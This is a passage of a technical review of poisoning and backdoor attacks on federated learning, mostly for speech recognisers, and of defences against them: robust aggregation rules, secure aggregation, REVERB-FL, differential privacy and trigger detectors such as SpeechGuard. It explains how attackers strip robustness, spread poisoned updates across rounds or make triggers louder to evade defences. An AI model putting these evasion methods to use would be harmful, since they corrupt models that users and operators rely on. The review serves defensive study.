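| Ordinary federated training | 85.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial training | 80.5 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial training, then unhardening | 85.0 | 0.4 |

The attack raised the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 4.5 points. A company that monitored only that accuracy might welcome the change. It would notice the damage only if it also tested the model on adversarial examples.

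The attacker in this test already had a vulnerable model to insert. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they showed how one to five clients could turn the robust model into a vulnerable one. The clients alter half of their images with PGD and label each altered image with the model's wrong answer, so training reinforces its mistakes. After five rounds, they train on only unaltered images for five more to recover ordinary accuracy. With only a few clients, the model overfits their data and loses some accuracy.

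A single large update is fairly easy to stop. When the server discarded the highest and lowest 5 percent of values for each weight before averaging, accuracy under attack stayed at 42.3 percent. But five malicious clients that spread the change over 20 rounds reduced accuracy to 1.1 percent. If all 40 clients take part, the server discards two values at each end, so at least three of five identical malicious values remain. Using the median instead was much safer and generally failed only when more than half of the clients were malicious.

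The median can make the model less robust when some honest clients lack the computing power for adversarial training. When only 15 of the 40 clients could generate adversarial examples, the model's robustness was 20 percent lower under the median than when all clients did an equal share. This is probably because the median follows the majority, and most clients were training on ordinary images. A federation of cheap phones could therefore lose much of its protection even without a malicious client.

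## What can the server do to limit poisoned updates?

A server that receives only updates can shrink the large ones (clipping), or combine all the updates using a rule that a few extreme values can't dominate. If it also has trusted recordings, it can retrain the combined model on them. Adding random noise, which is usually done for privacy, may also weaken an attack. Most tests of these defences use image models. *REVERB-FL* tested one of the defences on audio classification, and Apple has trained a federated speech recogniser with clipping and noise, but not under attack.

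### Limiting the size of each update

Norm clipping shrinks every update that is longer than a limit $C$:

$$u \;\leftarrow\; u \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{C}{\|u\|}\Big)$$

The norm $\|u\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. In the earlier ten-client example, nine honest clients send +0.1 for one weight and the attacker sends −5.9, which drags the average to −0.5. If the server clips each value to at most 0.2 in size, −5.9 becomes −0.2 and the average is

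$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 - 0.2}{10} = +0.07$$

With clipping, the model still moves in the right direction, but 30 percent more slowly than without the attack. Clipping depends on a limit close to the size of an honest update and on malicious clients being a small share of each round, since several of them together can still reverse the average.

The norm covers the whole update, so an attacker can also concentrate the permitted change on a few weights. A client that changes a million weights by 0.001 each sends an update with a norm of 1, and so does a client that changes only 100 weights by 0.1 each. At those 100 weights, the second client can cancel the combined changes of 99 honest clients that each change them by 0.001.

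Clipping has nevertheless done well in experiments. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) found that clipping weakened backdoors in a model of handwritten characters without hurting overall performance. *FedAttack* (2022) compared five defences for a federated recommendation system in which 5 percent of clients were malicious. Only clipping fully stopped the older attacks, but none of the five stopped the paper's own attack. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on small photographs from 90 to 26 percent, but three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time.

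### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no average with fixed weights can withstand even one client that sends arbitrary values, known as a Byzantine client. That client can always choose a value that cancels the others. A robust rule must therefore treat an update differently depending on what the other clients send.

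The median takes the middle value for each weight. If nine values are +0.1 and one is −5.9, the median is +0.1, and it would still be +0.1 if the attacker sent −1,000,000. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end also gives +0.1 here.

Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean also needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. If two of the ten clients send −2.9 and the server drops only one value from each end, one −2.9 remains among seven values of +0.1, and the result is −0.275. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that such an underestimate can lead to arbitrarily large errors. Overestimating has a price too. If $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ the true number of attackers and $\hat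 f$ the number the server prepares for, the best possible bound on the squared error is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

times the variation among honest updates. With 100 clients and no attackers, preparing for 40 makes this factor almost 13 times as large as preparing for five. The price is zero if all honest clients send the same update, and it grows as they differ.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which analysed the median and the trimmed mean, shows why clients with little data are a problem. If a share $\alpha$ of $m$ clients is malicious and each client has $n$ examples, the median's error is of the order

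$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac1n$$

Adding clients shrinks only the middle term. The last term is one divided by the client's number of recordings, so it is 0.0001 for an institution with 10,000 recordings but 0.5 for a phone with two recordings, as in Google's speech system. The trimmed mean avoids that term but needs stronger assumptions about how the honest values are distributed. Both guarantees assume that every client's data comes from the same distribution.

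Treating each weight separately can also lead to large errors. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if honest updates are assumed only to have limited variance, the median and the trimmed mean can have errors larger than the optimum by a factor of the square root of the number of weights. For a recogniser with 130 million weights, the worst-case factor is about 11,400.

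Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Choosing the update closest to all the others would be unsafe, because attackers can collude. Suppose eight of ten clients send +0.1 and one attacker sends −9.9. The average of all ten updates then lies at −1.01 if a second attacker sends exactly that value, and −1.01 has the smallest total squared distance to the rest. Krum avoids the trap by counting only near neighbours. The score of update $V_i$ is

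$$s(i) = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{the } n-f-2 \text{ closest}} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

and the server keeps the update with the lowest score. In this example, each honest update has six identical neighbours and a score of zero, so Krum picks +0.1.

Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows at most three attackers among ten clients. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient must also be less than about 21 percent of the gradient's length with one attacker among ten clients, and less than 5 percent with ten among 100. This limit is harder to meet late in training, when the gradient shrinks but the clients still differ.

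Attackers can exploit that variation against Krum as well as against the median. In *Fall of Empires* (2019), they defeated Krum by sending a tiny update in the direction opposite to the honest average. In a model with many weights, honest updates that scatter in different directions are farther from one another than from their average, so a malicious update near that average can look more typical than any honest one. In a ten-client experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 steps.

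### How an honest accent can look like an attack

Suppose all ten clients in a round are honest. Eight of them share a common accent, and their training raises one weight by 0.1. The other two have a rare accent that the model often mishears, and their training lowers the weight by 0.4. The plain average is zero, a compromise between the two groups. The median, Krum, and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end all give +0.1, so the rare accent has no influence. Clipping each change to 0.2 before averaging gives +0.04, which preserves some of the rare accent's influence.

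If the two unusual clients were attackers who sent −0.4, the server would receive the same ten numbers, so any rule that uses only those numbers would give the same result in both cases. To tell the speakers from the attackers, the server needs more information, such as trusted recordings of the accent.

The exclusion can also last. As the model adapts to the common accent, it keeps making large errors on the rare one, so updates from speakers with the rare accent stay unusual. The average word error rate would barely change. If these speakers produce 5 percent of the test words, and their word error rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall rate rises by one point. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect in a federated recogniser. In *FedAttack*'s recommendation system, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum sometimes reduced accuracy more than an attack on an undefended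 system did.

### Can newer rules cope with uneven data?

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) presents attacks that exploit non-IID data to get past existing robust aggregation rules. Its remedy, bucketing, is to average updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. These averages differ less than individual updates do, so an honest group is less likely to look extreme. But one attacker contaminates a whole group. If two of ten clients are malicious and the groups are pairs, they can spoil two of the five averages, which raises the malicious share from 20 to 40 percent.

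Nearest-neighbour mixing instead replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that such preparatory steps add computation and can reduce the share of attackers a rule withstands. It also gives a condition under which mixing improves a rule's guarantee. If $\kappa$ measures how strongly variation among honest clients can distort the rule, the malicious share must be below

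$$\frac{\kappa}{8 + 9\kappa}$$

This is always less than one ninth, so the theory doesn't guarantee any improvement once 12 percent of clients are malicious, although mixing might still help in practice. Mixing wouldn't help the two speakers in the example above. If the server is set to handle two attackers, each unusual update becomes the average of two values of −0.4 and six of +0.1, or −0.025, while the other eight stay at +0.1, so the median is still +0.1.

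In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule that doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. It starts from the plain average and uses each update's distance from it to estimate how likely the client is to be honest. It then recalculates the average with those probabilities as weights, repeating the process until the average stabilizes. They tested the rule on image classifiers with 20 clients. The table shows their results (in percent) for non-IID data consisting of small colour photographs. In one attack, malicious clients multiplied their updates by −4. In the other, they trained on pictures with a backdoor trigger.

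| Rule | Accuracy, 20% reversed | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Backdoor success, 20% malicious | Backdoor success, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 10 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
| Median | 85 | 64 | 47 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 84 | 64 | 98 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 90 | 88 | 8 | 8 |
| Bayesian rule | 89 | 88 | 8 | 8 |

Multi-Krum averages several updates with good Krum scores instead of keeping one. It did as well as the new rule, but the researchers set it to keep exactly as many updates as there were honest clients, a number a real server wouldn't know. The median and the trimmed mean were far better at protecting general accuracy than at stopping the backdoor. These rules treat each weight separately, so they can miss a backdoored update that has no extreme value at any single weight.

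These results show less about non-IID data than they appear to. Karakulev and colleagues also report nearly identical figures for an "IID" setting, but they drew each split of the data from a distribution in which every set of proportions is equally likely. Such splits are still quite uneven, so the experiment has no truly IID comparison. As in most of the image studies, only the labels were unevenly distributed, and the attackers didn't adapt to the rules.

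Some newer methods give the server its own information. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the server train on a small vetted dataset and use the resulting update as a reference direction. The server then turns each client's update towards that direction, with a stronger correction for updates that deviate more. They report that the method resists attacks well on image data, even when many clients are malicious and the data are very uneven. For speech, the outcome would depend on whose voices are in the vetted dataset. If it included no one with the rare accent, the server would turn those speakers' updates towards everybody else's.

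### What if the server can't see individual updates?

An update can reveal information about the speaker, so some federated systems hide individual updates from the server. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only their sum. Suppose client A's update is 0.1 and client B's is −5.9. They share a secret random number, say 7.3, which A adds to its update and B subtracts. The server receives 7.4 and −13.2, which look meaningless separately but add up to −5.8, the correct sum. Real protocols do this with many clients and handle those that drop out.

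Hiding individual updates from the server conflicts with most of the rules above. If the server can't see the updates, it can't find the median of their values, drop the highest ones, measure the distances Krum needs or clip an update that is too long. Clients could clip their own updates before hiding them, but a malicious client would skip that step. A cryptographic proof that a hidden update is within the limit could solve this, though every phone would have to do extra computation.

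A rule called RFA can work with secure aggregation because it relies on weighted averages. It computes them repeatedly to approximate the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. But as *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) explains, clients have to compute their own weights honestly, so RFA may help against corrupted recordings but not against a client that alters its software.

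The server could also divide the clients into groups, learn only each group's sum and take the median of the group averages. This has the same weakness as bucketing, since with 100 clients in ten groups, five attackers in five different groups are enough to control the median. Smaller groups make the median more robust but give each client less privacy.

### REVERB-FL

A server can avoid this conflict by working only on the combined model. In *REVERB-FL*, Peechara and Sahay average all the updates as usual and then retrain the combined model on trusted recordings. They argue that filtering updates requires the server to tell malicious clients from honest ones with unusual data, which is unrealistic.

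Before training starts, the server collects a reserve set of about 5 percent of all the data. It randomly samples the same share of each class from across the clients, who delete those recordings from their data. The server trains the initial model on the reserve set for three passes. After every round of FedAvg, it trains the combined model on the reserve set for one more pass before sending the model out. The server can also use FGSM, PGD, random noise or a mixture of these to make an adversarial copy of each reserve recording, which it adds to the set with the correct label.

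Peechara and Sahay tested this on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits, with ten clients and 60 rounds. They also tested it on UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes of city noise, with eight clients and 100 rounds. The classifier was a small convolutional network. The server picked 60 percent of the clients in each round. Half the clients were malicious, and these either used the poisoning method described earlier, with a limit of 0.02 for FGSM and PGD, or added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. In some tests, each malicious client picked one of these attacks at random in every round.

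Besides FedAvg, the comparison included three defences. USD-FL looks for malicious clients by comparing the outputs of their models. Deep SVDD learns what harmless model weights look like and flags anomalies. UDFed combines added noise, a search for colluding clients and anomaly detection. The table shows final accuracy (%) on unaltered test recordings, with PGD poisoning except in the first row:

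| Method | Digits, IID | Digits, non-IID | City sounds, IID | City sounds, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 94.4 | 97.1 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| FedAvg | 85.1 | 96.1 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| UDFed | 76.4 | 80.3 | 58.2 | 52.1 |
| USD-FL | 94.4 | 93.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Deep SVDD | 93.5 | 91.4 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| Reserve set, clean | 96.8 | 97.8 | 60.6 | 59.0 |
| Reserve set with PGD examples | 96.8 | 97.9 | 68.0 | 63.9 |
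| Reserve set with all three attacks | 97.3 | 98.1 | 66.8 | 62.4 |

Retraining on clean recordings was enough for the digits, while adversarial examples helped mainly with the harder city sounds. Peechara and Sahay claim an improvement of 10 to 15 percent under PGD on non-IID city sounds. Their best result is 12.3 points above the weakest defence but only 5.6 above plain FedAvg.

Random noise was a weak attack on the digits, where every method except UDFed stayed above 91 percent. Under the mixed attack, FedAvg fell to 12.7 percent on IID digits, although none of the three attacks alone had pushed it below 84.9 percent. An unstable run or a misplaced figure seems more likely than a real effect of mixing the attacks.

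The results for FGSM on non-IID digits also conflict. FedAvg scores 94.2 percent in the summary of all experiments but 79.9 percent in a test that repeated the training on ten splits of the data. In the repeated test, Deep SVDD reached 89.5 percent and every version of REVERB-FL reached about 96. REVERB-FL's benefit over FedAvg is therefore about 3 points or about 16, depending on which figure is right. The repeated test is better evidence because its margins of error are small and don't overlap.

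The paper lacks two comparisons that matter more. The first is with a model trained on the reserve set alone. AudioMNIST has 30,000 recordings, so the reserve set could contain about 1,500 labelled digits, and the server went through them more than 60 times. That might be enough to train a good digit classifier without any clients, in which case the experiment would show the value of clean central data more than the repair of poisoned updates. The second is with the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. With half of the ten clients malicious and six picked at random, honest clients would be in the majority in only about a quarter of rounds. These robust rules have no guarantee in the remaining rounds, so a reserve set might have an advantage, but the paper doesn't test this.

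### What does its convergence result assume?

Peechara and Sahay also prove that retraining speeds up learning. If the gap is the expected difference between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, then

$$\text{gap}_{t+1} \;\le\; (1-\mu\gamma_g)\,(1-\mu\gamma_r)^r\;\text{gap}_t + C'$$

Here $\mu$ describes the curvature of the loss, $\gamma_g$ and $\gamma_r$ are the step sizes for clients and server, and $r$ is the number of reserve steps per round. Suppose averaging alone multiplies the gap by 0.99 per round. If we ignore $C'$, the gap halves in 69 rounds. If the server adds 40 reserve steps per round that each multiply the gap by 0.999, the gap halves in 14 rounds.

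The proof assumes strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network doesn't have this property, and the researchers present the result as a description of general behaviour. The proof also needs smooth loss functions and limits on how much gradients vary within and between clients. The reserve set must closely represent all clients' data.

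Another assumption limits how far a malicious client can distort its gradient. This fits attacks that make small changes to a spectrogram, but it excludes an attacker who writes a value such as −5.9 or $10^{20}$ directly into the update. Even under these assumptions, the gap may not shrink to zero, because $C'$ includes the harm done by attackers. The gap also concerns average loss, so it could be small even if an attacker had planted an error on a rare phrase.

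### Where would the trusted recordings come from?

The reserve set is supposed to be clean, but it comes from the clients. If half the clients are malicious and all hold equal amounts of data, about half of the reserve set comes from attackers. In the experiments, malicious clients altered their data only during local training, after the server had collected its sample. A real attacker could submit mislabelled recordings from the start, and the server would then train on them in every round. The paper acknowledges that contamination may reduce performance, and it didn't test attackers who know about the defence.

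The server can at least inspect these recordings, unlike those that stay on the clients. Someone could listen to 1,500 spoken digits in under an hour, though hidden triggers would be harder to find. Checking transcription data would take much longer. Five percent of the 3,000 hours of English speech in Common Voice is 150 hours, and someone would have to compare every transcript with the audio.

Those recordings also have to leave the devices, which federated learning is meant to prevent. A company could use public recordings or pay volunteers instead, but their speech may differ from that of its users, and such differences can cause many errors. A recogniser that Pelikan and colleagues trained on 100 hours of audiobooks had a word error rate of 61.2 percent on Common Voice. Retraining on unrepresentative speech after every round could undo some of what the clients had taught the model.

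Transcription also lacks the fixed set of labels that REVERB-FL relies on. The server can collect examples of all ten digits, but not of every sentence people might dictate. If an attacker makes the model mistranscribe a name that never occurs in the reserve set, retraining on that set won't directly correct the error.

### Clipping plus noise

Differentially private training limits what a finished model can reveal about any one person. In each round, it clips the clients' updates to a norm of at most $C$ and adds random noise in proportion to $C$. The noise is meant to hide whether a particular person took part. Formally, if two training sets $D$ and $D'$ differ only by one user's recordings, then for any set $R$ of possible models

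$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

where $M$ is the training process. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Pelikan and colleagues consider $\varepsilon$ below 10 practically useful and set $\delta$ to one in a billion.

They trained a recogniser with about 250 million weights, starting from the audiobook model. The clients were 34,753 Common Voice speakers with about 1,600 hours of English, and about 1,024 of them took part in each of some 2,000 rounds. With one clipping limit for the whole update, noise did a lot of damage, because some layers change far less than others and the noise drowned out their changes. Giving each layer its own limit helped greatly:

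| Noise level | Word error rate, one limit (%) | Word error rate, limit per layer (%) | $\varepsilon$ in the simulation | $\varepsilon$ projected for more users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 19.1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 31.1 | 20.4 | 120 million | 7.2 with 70 million users |
| $10 \times 10^{-6}$ | not given | 23.7 | 11 million | 4.5 with 7 million users |

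Central training reached a word error rate of 17.8 percent. The useful privacy values are projections for a system with about 205,000 clients per round. In the simulation, $\varepsilon$ was in the millions, which gives no meaningful protection. Pelikan and colleagues assume that the word error rate would stay the same at the larger scale. That is plausible, since more clients usually helped in their tests, but nobody has yet trained a model with both the reported accuracy and the reported privacy.

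### Does privacy protect against poisoning?

The differential privacy guarantee limits the effect that any one user, including a malicious one, can have on the model. At $\varepsilon = 7.2$, one user's data can make any outcome at most about 1,340 times as likely. If a particular planted error had a one-in-a-million chance of arising without the attacker, its chance with the attacker would be at most 0.13 percent. With two colluding users, the factor is 1.8 million and the limit exceeds 100 percent, so the guarantee gives no protection against this error. The guarantee covers malicious users only if the server enforces the clipping. If phones clip their own updates because secure aggregation hides them from the server, an attacker can skip the clipping.

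Noise gives little protection against a larger group of malicious clients. In the projected system with 70 million users, a single clipped update can shift the average by about $4.9 \times 10^{-8}$ in a chosen direction, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $3 \times 10^{-8}$. If 0.1 percent of the clients in a round push together, they shift the average by more than 300 times that standard deviation. Clipping is more useful than noise because it stops those clients from sending larger updates than anyone else.

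Clipping protects less than its limit suggests. In Pelikan and colleagues' experiments, an average honest update had a norm of 0.7, and they clipped updates to a norm of 0.01. Without noise, limits as low as $10^{-8}$ did no harm, because the server's optimiser rescales the combined update. The limit therefore restricts each client's influence on the direction of the step, but not the step's length. If 1,024 clipped updates pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and 32 colluding clients could contribute as much to the step as all the others combined. In practice, honest updates agree to some extent, so an attacker would need more than 32 clients, though fewer as training nears its end.

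Experiments on other tasks have produced conflicting results on how well clipping combined with noise works. Sun and colleagues found that clipping with a little noise weakened backdoors in handwriting recognition without reducing overall performance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor in word prediction remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5 percent of the clients in a round, and that settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. The number of attackers and the difficulty of the planted task could explain much of the difference, since Sun and colleagues found that an attack's success depends largely on both. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is about backdoor attacks on differentially private federated learning, so an attacker need not rely on methods designed for undefended systems.

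A privacy guarantee also limits what the model can learn from one honest speaker with a rare accent as strictly as it limits what an attacker can teach it. Pelikan and colleagues didn't include malicious clients in their experiments, but they published their code, so other researchers could repeat the training with some speakers' transcripts or updates altered.

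## Can poisoned recordings and triggers be detected?

A defender can look for poisoned recordings before training or for triggers in the finished model's audio input. Only the clients can check the training recordings. An honest client can look for sounds or transcripts that an outsider has added, but a malicious client will skip the check or report that it found nothing. Checking the finished model's input avoids this problem, since the person using the recogniser normally wants it to work properly.

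Most of the evidence on detection comes from centrally trained models that recognise single spoken commands. The detectors tested on these models would need considerable changes to work on models that transcribe sentences.

### Grouping recordings by how they sound

A program that looks for false labels needs a way to judge the sound without relying on those labels. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands*, do this in four steps:

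1. Train a network called DINO on all the recordings, including the poisoned ones, but without their labels.
2. Use the network to turn each recording into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. Sort the representations into 1,000 clusters of similar recordings.
4. Find the most common label in each cluster and discard the recordings with any other label.

DINO ("distillation with no labels") trains two networks, a teacher and a student, on versions of the same recording with different noise and echoes. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. For the outputs to match despite the noise, the networks have to capture what the two versions share, such as the spoken word.

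Suppose a cluster contains 60 similar recordings, 56 labelled "unknown word" and four labelled "left". The program discards the four. The full defence then uses the remaining recordings to find the combinations of numbers that best separate the labels, and clusters the whole collection again.

The main test used 85,511 recordings from Speech Commands in 12 classes. The attacker added a quiet clap to a tenth of the unknown words, about 5,400 recordings, and relabelled them "left". Thebaud and colleagues also tried random removal and two older methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for unusual patterns in what a model learns from the poisoned data. All figures are percentages:

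| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned recordings removed | Honest recordings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Random removal | 99.51 | 29.78 | 30.04 |
| Activation clustering | 99.26 | 4.23 | 24.39 |
| Spectral signatures | 99.51 | 70.27 | 43.29 |
| DINO, clustering once | 1.72 | 99.57 | 7.42 |
| DINO, clustering twice | 0.25 | 99.72 | 5.50 |

A filter has to find nearly all the poisoned recordings, because a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate jump. When the trigger was a dog's bark, the defence removed 97.6 percent of the poisoned recordings, but about 130 remained and the attack still worked 22 percent of the time.

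The defence failed when the clap was at half volume instead of a tenth. It removed only 0.02 percent of the poisoned recordings, and the attack success rate stayed at 99.5 percent. A likely reason is that the louder clap made these recordings sound alike, so they formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. Thebaud and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence, but this result suggests that a malicious client could evade it by making the clap louder.

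The method needs no trusted recordings, but it also discards clean ones. With no attack, it discarded 5.45 percent of the data, and accuracy fell from 94.6 to 93.8 percent. The loss of data may be larger for people with unusual voices, whose "no" could end up in a cluster of other people's "go". Thebaud and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.26 percent in the main test by removing recordings only from the class that looked most suspicious. But when the attacker relabelled "no" as "left", the program picked the wrong class because there were so few poisoned recordings, and the attack worked 97.5 percent of the time.

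### Could clients do this themselves?

The experiment had about 86 recordings per cluster. A hospital with thousands of recordings could run the method on its own data, but a phone with two recordings would have too few. The majority vote also needs many recordings with the same label, and people rarely dictate the same sentence twice.

For transcription, a client could compare each transcript with the shared model's output and set aside those that differ a lot. But honest corrections also differ from that output, so in a system that learns from corrections, like that of Xiao and colleagues, this filter would remove the most useful training data.

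Clients could also watch how quickly the model learns each example. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a study of classification, reports that a model learns backdoored data much faster than clean data. In the defence it describes, clients use the loss to isolate suspicious examples, then train the model to forget the link between those examples and the attacker's label. A further training step restores ordinary accuracy. On a phone, the model might also quickly learn a phrase that the owner dictates every day, so fast learning alone would be weak evidence of an attack.

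These checks could help an honest client whose recordings contain an attacker's sound from a nearby loudspeaker, but they can't stop a client whose owner wants to keep the poisoned recordings.

### SpeechGuard

In *SpeechGuard*, which they first presented at a 2024 conference, Xin and Lv (2026) look for triggers while the model is in use. They rely on a side effect of strong backdoors: a trigger often forces the same answer even when other sounds are present. The program makes many copies of the incoming recording and mixes a different piece of audio into each, 10 decibels below the speech. It then measures how uncertain the model is about the copies, using the average entropy:

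$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $M$ is the number of possible words, and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives word $i$ for copy $n$. Suppose there are ten words. If the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits. If it gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits. The program flags recordings with a low average entropy.

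Xin and Lv used 1,000 clean recordings to set the threshold and another 100 recordings to mix into the input. They tested the method on ten commands from Speech Commands and on the spoken digits of AudioMNIST, with a convolutional network and a network with an LSTM layer. The triggers were random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a pulse that they call ultrasonic, although at 6,000 hertz people can hear it. Poisoning 1 percent of the training data gave attack success rates above 99 percent. The table shows the percentage of triggered recordings that the detector missed, first with the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms and then for 5 percent:

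| Trigger | Commands, convolutional | Commands, LSTM | Digits, convolutional | Digits, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 → 0 | 2.9 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 | 5.9 → 5.6 |
| Environmental sound | 1.5 → 0.8 | 16.1 → 6.5 | 0 → 0 | 11.4 → 10.0 |
| Pulse | 0.7 → 0.1 | 10.0 → 5.2 | 1.5 → 0.1 | 7.3 → 6.3 |

Xin and Lv chose the false-alarm rates in advance as targets, so the actual rates may differ for new speakers and rooms. Even for similar speech, the true rate for the 1 percent target could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.7 percent, because only the ten lowest values among 1,000 recordings determine the threshold.

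Noise and unusual voices tend to make the model less certain, which raises the entropy and makes a recording look clean to this detector. False alarms are more likely for very clear speech that the model still recognises with another sound in the background. A recogniser that stays accurate in noise could therefore cause more false alarms than one that doesn't.

### Removing the trigger from a flagged recording

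SpeechGuard's second stage tries to remove the trigger from a flagged recording so that the recording doesn't have to be rejected. It uses a mask, a grid of ones and zeros laid over the spectrogram. The mask keeps the cells in which the speech has more energy than the trigger and silences the others. A neural network learns to predict the mask, and the program then turns the remaining cells back into sound.

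This lowered the attack success rate below 10 percent in every test. On the commands, the model then recognised 86 to 95 percent of the recordings that had contained the environmental sound or the pulse, but only 61 percent of those that had contained random noise. Random noise spreads over the whole spectrogram, so removing it also removes speech.

The mask harms clean recordings in the same way. When Xin and Lv applied it to clean commands, accuracy fell by 32 to 36 percentage points with the mask for random noise and by 1 to 11 points with the other two. The overall loss in accuracy would still be small, because only flagged recordings go through this stage. If 1 percent of clean recordings were flagged by mistake, even a 36-point loss on those would lower accuracy on all clean speech by less than 0.4 points.

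The mask is harder to train outside an experiment because it requires 100 triggered recordings and their clean counterparts, usually of the same word. The backdoored model gives the wrong word for a triggered recording, so someone might have to listen to each one to find a match.

Xin and Lv didn't test an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could train the model on triggered recordings that are mixed with other speech but correctly labelled, so that the trigger works only when nothing else is audible. The detector's added sounds would then disable the trigger and make the recording look clean. However, the trigger would also often fail in noisy rooms. A trigger based on pitch or on someone's voice would be difficult to mask, because it doesn't occupy a separate part of the spectrogram that could be removed.

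The detector would also have trouble with sentences. A trigger that changes only one word leaves the model as uncertain as usual about the others, so the average uncertainty over a sentence might hardly change. The detector would need to examine each word separately. *STEP*, a newer detector of audio backdoors, also relies on stability.

### What is known about KDDF?

The Knowledge Distillation Defense Framework (KDDF), which Chen, Ke and colleagues presented at a 2023 conference, is one of the few defences for federated speech models. According to Peechara and Sahay, it detects triggers when the finished model is in use, but doesn't address recordings that malicious clients alter with gradient methods, which is the attack their own defence targets.

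Peechara and Sahay call KDDF's task automatic speech recognition, but the model may not transcribe sentences, since Mai's thesis and SpeechGuard use the same term for models that choose one word from a short list. Their account also omits the detection rate, any loss of accuracy on clean speech, and how the teacher and student work together. It therefore provides no basis for ranking KDDF against the other detectors.

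In ordinary knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. A common loss is

$$\sum_c p_{\text{teacher}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(c)}{p_{\text{student}}(c)}$$

which is zero when the two models give every possible output $c$ the same probability. One way to build a detector from this would be to distil a student using only trusted clean recordings and then compare the two models. If a recording of "no" contains a trigger, the backdoored teacher might answer "yes" with a probability of 0.95 while the student, which has never seen the trigger, answers "no". The disagreement would raise an alarm.

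This works only if the student doesn't inherit the backdoor. *BeDKD* (2025), a defence for text models, notes that ordinary distillation can teach the student the backdoor along with the normal task. If the training data include triggered recordings, the student learns to output "yes" too. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher has the backdoor from the beginning. According to *BeDKD*, some methods avoid the problem by using clean data, but they need a lot of it. For speech, the clean data would also need to cover many kinds of voices. Otherwise the student might mistranscribe a speaker with a rare accent whom the teacher transcribes correctly, and the detector would treat that person's voice as a trigger.

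### Changing the sound and comparing the transcripts

A simpler detector transcribes a recording, alters it slightly, transcribes it again and compares the results. The alteration could be removing high frequencies, reducing noise, or rounding the samples more coarsely. The transcript of normal speech should change little, while a carefully calculated adversarial example may stop working. WaveGuard detects adversarial audio this way.

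SpeechGuard flags a recording when the model's output stays the same under disturbance, whereas a transcript comparison flags one when the output changes. A defender could use both, since making a trigger sturdy enough to survive filtering would make it easier for SpeechGuard to detect.

Ordinary noise makes the comparison less reliable. If a trigger removes "not" from the eight-word sentence "do not send the money to anna today" and filtering restores it, the transcripts before and after filtering differ by one word, or about 12 percent. For a harmless recording of the same sentence made in a car, they might differ by two words, or 25 percent. A threshold of 20 percent would flag the harmless recording and miss the attack.

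Denoising can also remove a trigger without detecting it. *GhostWord* found that cutting out the parts without speech disables a ringtone at the start of a recording. *Hidden in Plain Sound* also considers voice activity detection, which finds the stretches that contain speech. A filter that removes everything above 4,000 hertz would erase SpeechGuard's pulse, but also much of the sound that distinguishes "s" from "f".

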